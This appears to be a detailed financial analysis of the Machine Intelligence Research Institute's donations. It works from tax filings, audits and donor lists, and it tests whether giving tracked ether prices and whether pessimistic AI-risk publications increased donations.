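MIRI's pages conflict on when the MKR donor first gave. In its 2021 announcement, MIRI said the donor gave $1.01 million in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in 2017. But MIRI's list of its largest contributors shows this investor giving in 2018 and 2021, and separately lists "a different anonymous Ethereum cryptocurrency investor in 2017".

The earlier date is more likely because MIRI's 2018 return reported only $208,943 of noncash gifts, across 139 donations, which is too little to include a million dollars of ether. The date could still be 2018 if the donor or a payment company converted the ether to dollars before MIRI received it. Or the investor may have given in both years, with each page mentioning only one gift.

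The yearly table lists the $1.01 million under 2017. Counting it in 2018 instead would raise remaining contributions for 2017 to between $1.9 million and $2.5 million, and lower those for 2018 to about $3.3 million.

MIRI hasn't said how much the second anonymous investor gave, but the order of its donor list allows a rough estimate. Donors whose totals are public appear from largest to smallest, and this investor is between the Thiel Foundation, at $1,627,000, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on existential risk, at $1,101,000. If MIRI ranked the anonymous donors the same way, this investor gave an amount between those two totals.

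MIRI's donor page credits Buterin with $5,411,216 in total. Subtracting the 2021 gift leaves $1,033,057 in earlier giving, which MIRI describes as including "major support" for its 2017 fundraiser. The yearly table counts all of this in 2017, which may slightly overstate Buterin's giving that year.

Under these assumptions, four donors gave between $4.4 million and $4.9 million of the $5.8 million that MIRI received in 2017. The remaining contributions were lower than in 2016, even though the total more than doubled.

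### Thiel, Tallinn and SFF

The Thiel Foundation gave MIRI $1.6 million, nearly all of it before 2015, when MIRI was small and the money mattered more. In 2021, MIRI's donor page listed the foundation as a past contributor, which meant it had given less than $500 since the start of 2015.

If the foundation's total includes the 2006 and 2007 matching funds, at most $1.3 million of it is left for 2010 to 2014, or about 27% of MIRI's contributions in those years. The foundation's Form 990-PF filings should show the year of each grant.

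SFF's and Tallinn's contributions are difficult to separate. SFF runs the selection process, but Tallinn funded its grants to MIRI in the first half of both 2020 (Longterm Wiki) and 2021 (Longterm Wiki). MIRI's November 2021 donor page lists Tallinn but not SFF, although SFF had recommended grants to MIRI by then. The 2026 page lists both. The two entries total $5.0 million, but this may count some grants twice.

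SFF is also missing from MIRI's list of donors who gave at least $500,000, although the donor page lists $3.4 million from SFF. Neither list is reliable enough to use alone.

### The Schedule A calculation

Schedule A provides a check on the size of the two May 2021 gifts. According to Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research*, the Schedule A in MIRI's 2024 return counts far less for 2021 than the 2021 return does, and the 2022 return gives the same figure as the 2024 return.

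| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contributions for 2021 on line 1h | $25,771,321 |
| Support for 2021 on later Schedule As | $5,307,865 |
| Amount left out | $20,463,456 |
| Sale price of the MKR tokens | $15,592,829 |
| Buterin's gift, at its announced value | $4,378,159 |
| The two gifts together | $19,970,988 |
| Amount left out that the two gifts don't explain | $492,468 |
| Net loss on asset sales in 2021 | $495,133 |

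The last two amounts differ by only $2,665. This is consistent with MIRI having recorded the tokens at slightly more than their sale price and excluded the two gifts from Schedule A at their recorded values.

This is an inference, because the schedule doesn't name the gifts that MIRI treated as unusual grants. Two other figures support it.

MIRI had $13,968,747 of donor-restricted money at the end of 2021, according to Siviq's data. The part of the MKR gift that was still restricted should have been $13,585,297. That leaves $383,450 for other restricted projects, which is plausible because MIRI held $424,083 of restricted money at the end of 2018, before the MKR gift.

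The other is the public share of MIRI's support on the 2021 Schedule A, which was 61.32%. Each private donor's gifts count as public only up to 2% of total support over five years. If MIRI had included the two large gifts, this limit would have been about $1.0 million, and the public share could have reached 61.5% only if no other private donor had exceeded the limit. But even without the two gifts, private donors exceeded the limit by a total of $9.2 million over 2018 to 2022. With the gifts included, the 2021 share would have been well below 61%, so MIRI almost certainly left them out of that year's schedule as well.

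MIRI would have passed the IRS's one-third test either way, though not comfortably. Its public share for 2020 to 2024 was 66.13%. Including the two gifts would have cut it to about 35%:

1. Total support would rise from $18.1 million to $38.5 million, which puts the 2% limit at about $771,000.
2. The two gifts would exceed that limit by $18.9 million.
3. Other private donors' excess was $4.4 million, so at least $13.5 million would still count as public support.
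4. Dividing $13.5 million by $38.5 million gives 35%.

Schedule A also understates how much MIRI relied on large grants. If MIRI treated Good Ventures' part of the 2020 grant as a private donor's gift, that part alone should have produced an excess of $5.9 million, but the excess for all private donors in 2020 to 2024 was only $4.4 million. At least some of Open Philanthropy's money probably reached MIRI through a public charity, whose gifts usually aren't subject to the 2% limit.

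### How far did ordinary giving fall in 2022?

After the two May gifts, $5.3 million of MIRI's 2021 contributions is left. Open Philanthropy's grant probably supplied 73% to 83% of that. Once it is gone too, the apparent collapse in 2022 disappears:

| What is counted | 2021 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contributions | $25.8 million | $1.6 million | −94% |
| Excluding the two May gifts | $5.3 million | $1.6 million | −70% |
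| Also excluding Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant | $0.9–1.5 million | $1.6 million | +10% to +73% |

MIRI's contributions fell by $24.2 million between 2021 and 2022. The two gifts and the Open Philanthropy grant had brought in between $24.3 million and $24.8 million, so their absence explains the entire fall. The gifts were one-off, and the grant's term had ended before either essay came out. However, the income figures can't rule out that the essays discouraged Open Philanthropy from making another large grant later in 2022.

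I would not be confident that ordinary giving rose, though.

MIRI's donor page later added an unexplained $1.17 million to Open Philanthropy's total, and some of that money may have arrived in 2022. MIRI received $936,227 in grants that year, according to its *Independent Auditors Report for 2023* (2024). At the extreme, if all of those grants came from Open Philanthropy, everyone else gave $662,330, a fall of 28% to 55%.

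That extreme is unlikely. In July 2022, the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page still listed Open Philanthropy's total as a little over $14.7 million, so Open Philanthropy had apparently given little or nothing more in the first half of the year. Ordinary giving most likely stayed at about the same level, but a moderate rise or fall would also fit the records.

### What the remaining contributions still include

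Remaining contributions are not the same as small donations, because they still include large gifts whose year is unknown.

This is clearest in 2018, when $4.3 million remains, more than twice as much as in 2016 or 2019. Small donors are very unlikely to have given that much in one year and then stopped. A gift in dollars from the MKR donor would explain some of it if the 2018 date on MIRI's list is right. Part of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's $1.1 million could also belong to 2018. The 2020 figure of around $3 million probably has a similar explanation.

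Comparing the donor pages from November 2021 and April 2026 shows who kept giving after the MKR windfall:

| Donor | Total, November 2021 | Total, April 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFF | Not listed | $3,372,000 | Unclear |
| Open Philanthropy | $14,758,050 | $15,925,143 | $1,167,093 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1,085,447 | $1,631,447 | $546,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | $250,252 | $412,252 | $162,000 |
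| Blake Borgeson | $350,492 | $510,492 | $160,000 |
| EA Funds Long-Term Future Fund | $678,994 | $788,994 | $110,000 |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5,411,216 | $5,411,216 | $0 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $1,101,000 | $1,101,000 | $0 |
| Jed McCaleb | $773,137 | $773,137 | $0 |

By November 2021, Buterin, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and McCaleb, who developed the Ripple and Stellar payment networks, had given MIRI a combined $7.3 million. The page lists no later gifts from them. Either they had stopped giving, at least publicly, before "Death with Dignity" appeared, or they had no reason to give again while MIRI held more than $20 million.

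SFF became a much more important donor over the same period. It had given nearly $900,000 by July 2022, according to the EA Forum page. If its $3.4 million total includes the full $1.6 million match from the 2025 appeal, it gave roughly $0.9 million between July 2022 and that appeal. MIRI's contributions for 2023 and 2024 together were only $1.8 million, so SFF may have provided a large part of them.

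MIRI counted 4,596 contributors in November 2021 and 4,813 in April 2026, an increase of only 217 over a period that includes all four pessimistic publications and the 2025 appeal. The 2026 count may be out of date, since an older MIRI page gave 4,488 donors, fewer than the 2021 count, alongside an audit completed in October 2024. If the 2026 count is roughly right, very few people gave to MIRI for the first time in those years.

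## Did donations to MIRI follow cryptocurrency prices?

Donations to MIRI only partly followed cryptocurrency prices. MIRI received large gifts from cryptocurrency holders in 2017 and 2021, when prices were rising fast, and the 2018 slump reduced donations to its year-end appeal. Prices explain little about donations in most other years. In 2024, ether's average price was higher than in any earlier year, but MIRI received less than in any other year since at least 2010.

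One reason to expect donations to MIRI to follow cryptocurrency prices is that rising prices make crypto holders richer. Ether went from about $8 to about $750 during 2017, so people who had held it since January had much more to give by December.

The other reason is tax. Selling coins at a profit incurs tax on the gain, but donating them to a charity does not, according to the IRS. Donors who have held the coins for more than a year can also generally deduct the coins' full market value. Suppose a donor bought ether for $10,000 and it is now worth $750,000. At a 20% tax rate, selling first would cost $148,000 in tax and leave $602,000 to give away, whereas the charity would receive the full $750,000 if the donor gave the coins directly. The saving depends on how far the price has risen since the donor bought, so someone who bought at a peak may have no tax reason to give coins for years,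 even if the price still looks high to others.

Donations from crypto holders as a group do seem to follow prices. Fidelity Charitable, which runs donor-advised funds, received about $70 million in cryptocurrency in 2017, ten times as much as the year before, according to Fortune's *Bitcoin Charity Donations Soared 10-Fold Last Year, Fidelity Says* (2018). CoinDesk's *Fidelity's Charity Arm Raised $28M in Crypto Donations Last Year* (2021) reported that the amount fell to $30 million in 2018 and $13 million in 2019, then recovered to $28 million in 2020. Fidelity Charitable credited the recovery to the price surge at the end of 2020 and to the tax saving.

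MIRI depends on far fewer donors than Fidelity Charitable does, so it could easily miss out on a general boom or get a huge gift in a slump. Its records also don't show that some gifts came from crypto, such as when a donor-advised fund sells coins and sends MIRI dollars.

### Three year-end fundraisers

MIRI ran appeals at the end of 2017, 2018 and 2019, and then none until 2025. The ether prices below come from *Ethereum price*, a table of the price on the first of each month.

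| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | $2,504,625 | $951,817 | $601,120 |
| Donors | 358 | 348 | more than 259 |
| Share from crypto | 66% | about 6% | not published |
| Ether on 1 December | $467 | $119 | $151 |
| Ether on the following 1 January | $773 | $141 | $131 |

In 2017, MIRI received about $1.65 million in cryptocurrency, mainly bitcoin and ether. About 90% of it came from six people. MIRI lists $763,970 in ether from Vitalik Buterin, $367,575 from Christian Calderon and $59,251 from Marius van Voorden. The poker players Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley also paid a $300,000 match in cryptocurrency.

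In 2018, crypto holders gave roughly $57,000 and everyone else gave about $895,000, slightly more than the $852,000 given in ordinary money in 2017. The 62% fall in the total therefore came entirely from crypto, while the number of donors barely changed.

MIRI's 2017 figure covers gifts made in cryptocurrency, while its 2018 figure covers gifts from people who held cryptocurrency, which might include some dollars. The broader definition would tend to raise the 2018 figure and so understate the drop. Without the poker players' $300,000 match, crypto giving still fell from about $1.35 million to $57,000. MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* also attributes the smaller crypto share to lower prices.

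Some people kept giving ether during the slump. In November 2018 the company WeTrust ran a campaign that matched ether donations, using a formula that favoured charities with many donors. MIRI's supporters made 64 donations totalling about 148 ether, more than any other participating charity received. Those coins were worth about $17,500 at the price on 1 December, but would have been worth $114,000 at the price on 1 January that year. A price fall can therefore shrink a charity's income even if its donors give just as many coins.

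But prices don't explain why MIRI's appeal raised 37% less in 2019 than in 2018, since ether cost about the same in December of both years.

### MIRI's explanations for 2019

MIRI had hoped for $1 million in 2019. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* gives eight possible reasons for the shortfall and says it doesn't know how much each one mattered:

- Ether was much cheaper than in 2017. Some donors had told MIRI explicitly that they were waiting for a better price before giving again.
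- MIRI kept its research private by default. Several donors disagreed with the policy or felt unable to judge work they couldn't read.
- Changes to US tax deductions in 2018 had led some supporters to give different amounts at different times.
- MIRI took part in one outside matching campaign, down from three in 2018.
- MIRI had grown a lot, so some donors may have thought that an extra dollar would do more good elsewhere.
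- One to four large donors strongly affect each year's result, and many of them give only once or irregularly. In 2019 nobody gave more than $100,000, and only two gifts exceeded $50,000.
- Some supporters had stopped "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate, and had gone to work directly on the problems they cared about.
- MIRI had encouraged people to give sooner rather than later, which may have moved some donations forward to 2017 and 2018.

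Donations seem to have fallen from 2018 mainly because MIRI lost matching campaigns. Matching money made up about 37% of the 2018 total, or roughly $352,000. Of this, $229,000 came from Double Up Drive, a challenge that Smith ran with other poker players. The only outside match MIRI describes for 2019, from Facebook, supplied $45,915. The loss of Double Up Drive's money alone accounts for 65% of the $350,697 fall, not counting any extra donations the match may have attracted in 2018.

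The donors who told MIRI they were waiting are still the most direct evidence in these records that prices influenced giving, because they stated their reason. Their explanation implies that a slump postpones some gifts instead of cancelling them, so a recovery should bring a burst of giving. The gifts of May 2021 fit that prediction, though MIRI never said who had been waiting.

Without its four largest contributions (Buterin, Calderon, the poker players' match and $100,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative), the 2017 appeal would have raised about $973,000, close to the 2018 total. The chance absence of a few rich supporters could therefore produce the same pattern as a price effect. The two explanations overlap, however, because three of the four contributions arrived as cryptocurrency.

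### A correction to the 2017 total

The 2017 fundraiser post helps settle two uncertain points in that year's accounts. It mentions a $1.01 million ether donation in May, which supports 2017 as the date of the first gift from the anonymous investor who later gave the MKR tokens. It also mentions a $1.25 million payment from Open Philanthropy in October. This is exactly a third of the grant announced that year, so Open Philanthropy was evidently paying in yearly installments.

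However, the estimate that the second anonymous investor gave $1.1–1.6 million in 2017 is hard to believe given the post's other figures. It leaves only $0.9–1.5 million for all the smaller donors that year, but the December appeal raised $1.74 million without Buterin, and the post names no other donor who gave close to a million that month. MIRI also ranked Buterin's $763,970 as the third-largest single contribution in its history at that point, behind the Open Philanthropy payment and the May gift. The second investor could have given several smaller amounts, but they wouldn't fit in the year's total unless MIRI booked much of December's money in 2018. More likely, the two entries on MIRI's donor list partly describe the same ether.

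Without the second investor, remaining contributions for 2017 come to about $2.6 million, up from $1.8 million in 2016. So giving beyond the identified large gifts probably grew during the boom, though the earlier estimate implied that it shrank.

The ether given in May and the cryptocurrency given in December made up at least 46% of MIRI's contributions for 2017. In 2018, all noncash gifts together made up less than 4%. Most of those gifts are listed on the return as "miscellaneous securities", according to Siviq, and may or may not have been cryptocurrency.

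Yet MIRI's total contributions fell by only 6% in 2018. About $3.3 million came from neither Open Philanthropy nor the December appeal, and public records don't show who gave it. Some may have come from donors who had sold cryptocurrency at a profit, since ether was above $1,000 at the start of February. But that is a guess, and the money could equally have come from people who owned no cryptocurrency.

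### The gifts of May 2021

Ether rose from $730 on 1 January 2021 to $2,946 on 1 May. In May, MIRI received the MKR tokens and Buterin's ether, together worth about $20 million. MKR is the governance token of MakerDAO, a project that runs on the Ethereum network, so both gifts came from the same boom.

Buterin made his gift close to a temporary peak in ether's price. MIRI valued the 1,050 ether at about $4,170 each. By 1 June the price had fallen to $2,634, and the same coins would have been worth about $2.8 million.

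Buterin's earlier donation of $763,970 was worth between 1,000 and 1,100 ether at late December 2017 prices, roughly the same number of coins as the 2021 gift. The 2021 gift was worth nearly six times as much in dollars because the price of ether had risen by that much. The higher price may not have prompted the gift, though. Buterin made it while selling and giving away a fortune in joke tokens that their creators had sent unsolicited, and MIRI called the donation a surprise.

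Other charities benefited from the same boom. Cryptocurrency gifts to Fidelity Charitable rose nearly twelvefold in 2021, to more than $330 million, according to its *2022 Giving Report*.

At MIRI, though, there is little sign of a broader increase in giving. Ether rose even higher in November 2021, to about $4,800, but MIRI announced no comparable gift. Excluding the two May gifts and Open Philanthropy's grant, MIRI received between $0.9 million and $1.5 million in contributions that year, less than in 2016, when ether averaged under $10.

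### The 2020 grant

MIRI received $7.6 million in 2020, more than in any previous year. Well over half of the money came from Open Philanthropy, so the total adds little support for the price explanation, even though ether also rose that year, from $131 to $730.

Open Philanthropy expected $1.46 million of that grant to come from Ben Delo of BitMEX, and this could have been crypto money, but Delo never paid it. According to an update to Karnofsky's *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* (2019), Open Philanthropy dropped the partnership after Delo faced legal charges, and Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna paid for all the affected grants instead.

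The timing also doesn't fit a link to cryptocurrency prices. Open Philanthropy awarded the grant in February 2020, when ether cost about $200, and MIRI announced it in April, before most of that year's price rise. In the same announcement, MIRI reported $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, so two more grantmakers had committed money before the boom.

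### The 2024 boom

Ether's average price rose by 70% in 2024, from $1,795 to $3,048. Fidelity Charitable received $786 million in cryptocurrency that year, 14 times as much as in 2023, according to its *2025 Giving Report*. But contributions to MIRI halved, to $595,907.

If crypto prices were the main influence on MIRI's income, 2024 should have been one of its best years. One possible reply is that MIRI wasn't really asking for money. It had planned a fundraiser for the end of 2024, its first since 2019, but dropped it because it had reserves of about $16 million, enough for just over two years. MIRI (2024) told supporters that it didn't urgently need more funds. When a reader asked why donors should choose MIRI, a member of its communications team replied that donors could reasonably wait for a proper appeal the following year.

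This is a good reply as far as it goes. A crypto holder choosing between charities in December 2024 would have had an obvious reason to pick one that was short of money. What happened in 2025 fits too. Fidelity Charitable's cryptocurrency gifts fell by more than half, to $326 million, according to Fidelity Charitable's *2026 Giving Report* (2026), while MIRI held an appeal and its contributions nearly quadrupled. (MIRI thinks the fall in crypto prices late that year may have cost it some donations.)

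Still, MIRI had no appeal running in May 2021 either, when two people gave it $20 million. Perhaps they could see that it needed the money more then. MIRI began 2021 with net assets of $9.6 million, about 15 months of spending at its 2020 rate, according to ProPublica's figures. MIRI also hadn't turned donors away in 2024. It said that gifts over the next few months would be especially useful as a sign of how much support its new plans had. Ether was above $3,700 at the start of December, but very little money came.

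So high cryptocurrency prices are not enough to bring in donations, because holders must also want to fund MIRI. Its reserves and its requests for money both seem to affect whether they do.

### A rank correlation

A rank correlation compares all the years at once by ranking them by ether's price and by contributions, then measuring how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. An ordinary correlation would depend heavily on the $25.8 million contributed in 2021, while a rank correlation counts 2021 only as the highest year.

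The formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of years and d is the difference between a year's two ranks. The average prices below come from MetalCharts' *Ethereum Price History*. Trading began in August 2015, so that year's average covers only five months.

| Year | Ether, average | Price rank | Contributions ($ million) | Contributions rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $0.90 | 1 | 1.58 | 3 | 4 |
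| 2016 | $9.80 | 2 | 2.28 | 5 | 9 |
| 2017 | $222 | 4 | 5.85 | 9 | 25 |
| 2018 | $481 | 6 | 5.52 | 8 | 4 |
| 2019 | $181 | 3 | 4.55 | 7 | 16 |
| 2020 | $308 | 5 | 7.63 | 10 | 25 |
| 2021 | $2,779 | 9 | 25.77 | 11 | 4 |
| 2022 | $1,982 | 8 | 1.60 | 4 | 16 |
| 2023 | $1,795 | 7 | 1.20 | 2 | 25 |
| 2024 | $3,048 | 10 | 0.60 | 1 | 81 |
| 2025 | $3,066 | 11 | 2.29 | 6 | 25 |

The last column adds up to 234, which gives a correlation of −0.06, close to zero. Leaving out 2021 and ranking the other ten years again gives −0.24. Yearly averages don't account for the timing of December gifts (ether's average price was higher in 2018 than in 2017, although it was far cheaper at the end of 2018 than at the end of 2017), but using year-end prices gives similar correlations of 0.03 with 2021 and −0.30 without it.

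These numbers are a slightly unfair test of the hypothesis, because ether has risen so much over the decade that ranking the years by price is almost the same as ranking them by date. A price of $1,795 would have been a huge boom in 2018, but in 2023 it meant a loss for anyone who had bought near the 2021 peak. The wealth effect and the tax saving both depend on how the price has changed, so it is better to compare price changes.

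The hypothesis does much better on that measure. MIRI's contributions moved in the same direction as ether's average price in eight of the ten years from 2016 to 2025, all except 2018 and 2024. The rank correlation between their yearly percentage changes is 0.55. It rises to 0.67 without Open Philanthropy's identified grants, which had nothing to do with crypto.

With ten pairs of numbers, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.55 about one time in ten. It would produce one at least as far from zero as 0.67 less than one time in twenty, but 0.67 is the highest of several versions, and trying several versions makes a high correlation more likely to turn up by chance. Two of the ten changes, the jump in 2021 and the sharp fall in 2022, mostly reflect two gifts that arrived in 2021 and were not repeated. Leaving out both changes lowers the 0.67 to 0.52 on eight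 years of data, which chance could easily produce.

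## Did donations rise after the 2022 essays and the 2023 TIME op-ed?

MIRI's income gives little evidence that alarming publications increase donations. Contributions may have risen a little in 2022, when "Death with Dignity" and "AGI Ruin" came out, but they fell by a quarter in 2023, the year of the TIME op-ed, and by half in 2024. It is harder to say what MIRI would have received without the publications. It had plenty of money in those years and hardly asked for more, so donations might well have fallen anyway.

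### Who says that alarm pays?

Soon after the op-ed, the technology writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt accused Yudkowsky of "Panic-as-a-Business" in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*. Weiss-Blatt argued that OpenAI's Sam Altman at least uses apocalyptic talk to sell real products, whereas the worst doomers sell only panic and make their living from it. According to Weiss-Blatt, a doomer tells frightened people to support his work because only he and a chosen few can prevent the catastrophe.

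The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar accusation that June in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He borrowed economists' distinction between the "Baptists" of Prohibition, who sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, and the "bootleggers", who made money from the ban. He argued that anyone who receives a salary or grants to spread panic about AI is probably a bootlegger, and described AI safety experts as "paid to be doomers".

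That passage links to ProPublica's page on MIRI, which is poor evidence. MIRI's auditors didn't sign its 2022 accounts until November 2023, so the newest return on the page in June was almost certainly for 2021 or earlier. A reader who followed the link would at best have seen the $25.8 million that MIRI received in 2021, before any of the four pessimistic publications.

By late 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had taken up the accusation, blaming public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). Sacks relied on research by Weiss-Blatt, who traces more than $1 billion of spending on existential risk to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Weiss-Blatt calls the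 movement top-down rather than grassroots.

Sacks's account reverses the order of events in the 2023 accusation, which was that writers scare the public and then collect its money. In his version, rich people who are already worried pay others to spread the worry. MIRI's history fits Sacks's account better, since three donors supplied about 60% of its contributions from 2010 to 2025. But those donors didn't obviously reward MIRI for becoming more pessimistic. Buterin has made no public gift to MIRI since 2021, and Open Philanthropy's last known large grant to it was in 2020.

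Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the movement is more fragmented than its critics think. Adelstein also said that wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious is no reason to dismiss it. This second point is a fair reply to anyone who cites the funding as such a reason, but it doesn't address whether warning about the danger is profitable.

### The argument over MIRI's salaries

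People on the EA Forum argued about MIRI's incentives in early 2026. The argument began in the comments on a copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), which compares Yudkowsky and Soares's book to theology. The three writers run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work, and one reader said this made it hard to take their criticism in good faith.

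In the comments on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Yarrow Bouchard replied that the same logic would condemn MIRI. Bouchard wrote that MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that the money would probably "dry up" if they announced that extinction was very unlikely. Another commenter, David T, said that peddling doom had become lucrative for MIRI and was indisputably profitable for Yudkowsky, but doubted that profit was Yudkowsky's motive.

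Thomas Kwa, a former MIRI intern, thought the salaries were unremarkable for the AI industry, and said that a researcher on OpenAI's Preparedness team starts at $310,000 to $460,000, plus perhaps $500,000 in shares. Kwa also suggested that a more moderate MIRI might attract more donations, because its views would be closer to the mainstream. Even Barnett thought it very unlikely that money much influenced Yudkowsky's views, and guessed that Yudkowsky could earn as much doing something unrelated to AI risk.

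Much of this disagreement is about which employers to compare MIRI with. Its pay looks modest next to an AI company's and very high next to a malaria charity's, which was David T's comparison. Kwa's argument also applies only to people an AI company would hire. Soares plausibly qualifies, since he was a software engineer at Google and Microsoft, but commenters disagreed about whether Yudkowsky does.

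Bouchard later explained that the original comment was meant to show how easily anyone can make such accusations, and agreed that the case against Yudkowsky was weak. Yudkowsky answered the prediction about money drying up by pointing out that MIRI had already changed its mission twice. In 2001 it went from building advanced AI as fast as possible to making it safe, and in the early 2020s it went from technical research to warning the world. Yudkowsky had kept the job through both changes.

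However, the more recent change is a weak test of what donors will tolerate. MIRI started 2022 with $29.6 million in net assets, more than five times its spending that year, so it could have paid its staff for years without any donations.

People give to MIRI because they think AI is dangerous, so the critics are right that its income depends on that belief. But the same is true of any charity that exists to prevent something bad. It is more useful to ask whether MIRI received more money after it went from calling AI very dangerous to calling disaster nearly certain.

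### The accounts for 2022 to 2024

The audits separate grants from other contributions. The other contributions are the better place to look for a reaction to the essays and the op-ed, because an alarmed reader can donate the same day, whereas a grantmaker may take months and often funds a particular project.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published that year | "Death with Dignity", "AGI Ruin" | TIME op-ed | – |
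| All contributions | $1,598,557 | $1,200,992 | $595,907 |
| Contributions apart from grants | $662,330 | $278,992 | $173,568 |
| Spending on fundraising | $134,589 | $158,442 | $22,430 |
| Spending on outreach | $193,521 | $948,460 | $1,758,514 |
| Total spending | $5,361,805 | $7,100,262 | $6,481,120 |
| Net assets at the start of the year | $29.6 million | $23.8 million | $19.7 million |

Contributions apart from grants fell by 58% in 2023 and by another 38% in 2024. The 2023 total was $278,992, enough to run MIRI for about two weeks. That is the most the op-ed could have raised on this line that year, and it includes gifts that arrived in January and February, before TIME published the op-ed.

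The op-ed also came out at a good time to raise money for AI safety. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier, and an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems was already in the news. MIRI (2024) said that AI extinction scenarios had received more scientific and popular attention over the previous two years. One might have expected donations to rise even if Yudkowsky had written nothing, so the fall is more surprising than it would have been in a year when AI got less attention.

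A rise in donations is more plausible after the 2022 essays than after the 2023 op-ed. Contributions beyond the identified large gifts may have risen in 2022 by as much as $0.7 million, enough to run MIRI for six or seven weeks. But they may have fallen if Open Philanthropy supplied much of the grant money. If the essays did increase donations, most of the increase had disappeared by the following year.

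The 2024 fall in gifts may be smaller than it looks, because unrestricted gifts and grants combined hardly changed. A single donor who switched from writing cheques to giving through a foundation could have moved about $100,000 from the gifts line to the grants line. There is no sign of such a switch in 2023, when grants also fell slightly.

Over these three years, MIRI received $3.4 million in contributions and spent $18.9 million. It covered most of the difference from savings, and its net assets had fallen to $15.2 million by the end of 2024. A salary of $600,000 is slightly more than the total contributions MIRI received in 2024. So if Yudkowsky profited from predicting doom that year, most of the money came from people who had donated before "Death with Dignity".

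MIRI's staff can see the date of each gift, which outsiders can't. In late 2024, twenty months after the op-ed, MIRI wrote that its new strategy might be easier or harder to fund than its old research, and it asked for donations partly to find out. If donations had risen sharply after the op-ed or either essay, MIRI would have had an obvious reason to mention it there, and would have been much less uncertain about funding.

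### The years without a fundraiser

MIRI ran no fundraiser from 2020 to 2024. Its previous fundraiser, at the end of 2019, raised slightly more than MIRI received in all of 2024. A single ordinary fundraiser could therefore have doubled that year's income.

MIRI had little need to ask for donations. According to MIRI, it had received major support in 2020 and 2021 and had scaled back its research while it reconsidered its strategy, which kept costs down. Throughout 2022 to 2024, its reserves were above the target of at least two years' spending given in MIRI (2025), so supporters had a good reason to give elsewhere.

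The lack of an appeal explains why donations were low better than it explains why they kept falling. MIRI made no appeal in 2022 either, yet it received more than twice as much that year as in 2024. Its reserves also shrank every year, which should have made a donor who cared only about need more willing to give.

The effect of not fundraising may build up over time. Some donors stop giving each year because they move, lose interest or have less to give, and a charity that makes no appeals does little to replace them. If donations fell by a third each year for that reason, $662,330 in 2022 would become about $442,000 in 2023 and $294,000 in 2024. The actual figures were well below those amounts, though a steeper rate of loss can't be ruled out.

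Lower spending on fundraising doesn't explain the 2023 fall in donations, because that spending rose by 18%. MIRI spent only $600 on advertising that year, and nearly all of its fundraising costs are a share of its employees' pay, which it estimates from how they spend their time. In 2023 staff evidently spent slightly more time raising money, or were paid more for it, but brought in less. Fundraising costs fell by 86% in 2024, so the explanation fits 2024 better.

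The op-ed could have helped only if donations would have fallen even further without it. If it doubled MIRI's contributions apart from grants in 2023, it brought in only about $139,000, half the total, and without it those contributions would have been 79% lower than in 2022. A fall that large is possible because a few people account for much of MIRI's income. The actual fall of $383,338 could be two or three donors who gave in 2022 but not in 2023.

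### Cryptocurrency, FTX and the change of strategy

Cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2022. By then, MIRI was receiving little cryptocurrency directly, less than $10,000 a year in 2022 and 2023 according to its accounts. The crash could still have made some donors poorer, including people who give in dollars. But it is a poor explanation for the later falls in contributions, because prices recovered during 2023 and rose further in 2024.

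FTX collapsed in November 2022, just before year-end giving. Roytburg notes that its founder, Bankman-Fried, had been one of the biggest benefactors of effective altruism. FTX isn't among MIRI's largest known donors, so the direct loss was probably small. But charities that had counted on FTX's money had to find other funders, and MIRI may have faced more competition for the same few donors. The op-ed came out four months later, so in the yearly accounts, a fall in donations that began with FTX would look like a reaction to the op-ed.

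MIRI also began to scale back its technical research in late 2020 and turned to public warnings and policy work in 2023. Its spending on outreach was nine times as high in 2024 as in 2022. People who had given to MIRI for its mathematics had a good reason to stop, even if they didn't mind the pessimism. MIRI said it didn't know how many of the funders who had supported its research in 2019 would support the new work.

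MIRI changed its strategy because it had become pessimistic, so the new strategy is not a separate cause whose effect should be subtracted. Its leaders had decided that safety research was going far too slowly to prevent a disaster, and that the remaining hope was to stop AI development by international agreement. If research donors left over the new strategy, the pessimism caused the loss of their donations, even if none of them had read "AGI Ruin".

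### Can a message be too bleak?

Someone who believes humanity will almost certainly go extinct may see little point in donating to prevent it. "Death with Dignity" anticipates this reaction and asks people to measure progress in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of survival and the chance of extinction. On that scale, raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% counts for about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. A donor who just wants humanity to survive would see a gain of 1 percentage point in the first case and 17 in the second, and might prefer to give to a cause with better prospects.

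This argument has limits, because raising humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point would still be worth an enormous amount to someone who takes the estimate seriously. A donor who thinks MIRI can do that cheaply should be eager to give. The discouragement would mostly affect people who suspect their money would change nothing.

The 2022 essays also offered no cure for sale, which Weiss-Blatt's description of a doomer depends on. Yudkowsky told readers that the existing safety proposals, including MIRI's, would not work. The op-ed did propose a remedy, a worldwide halt that governments would have to enforce, but readers could support it without donating to MIRI.

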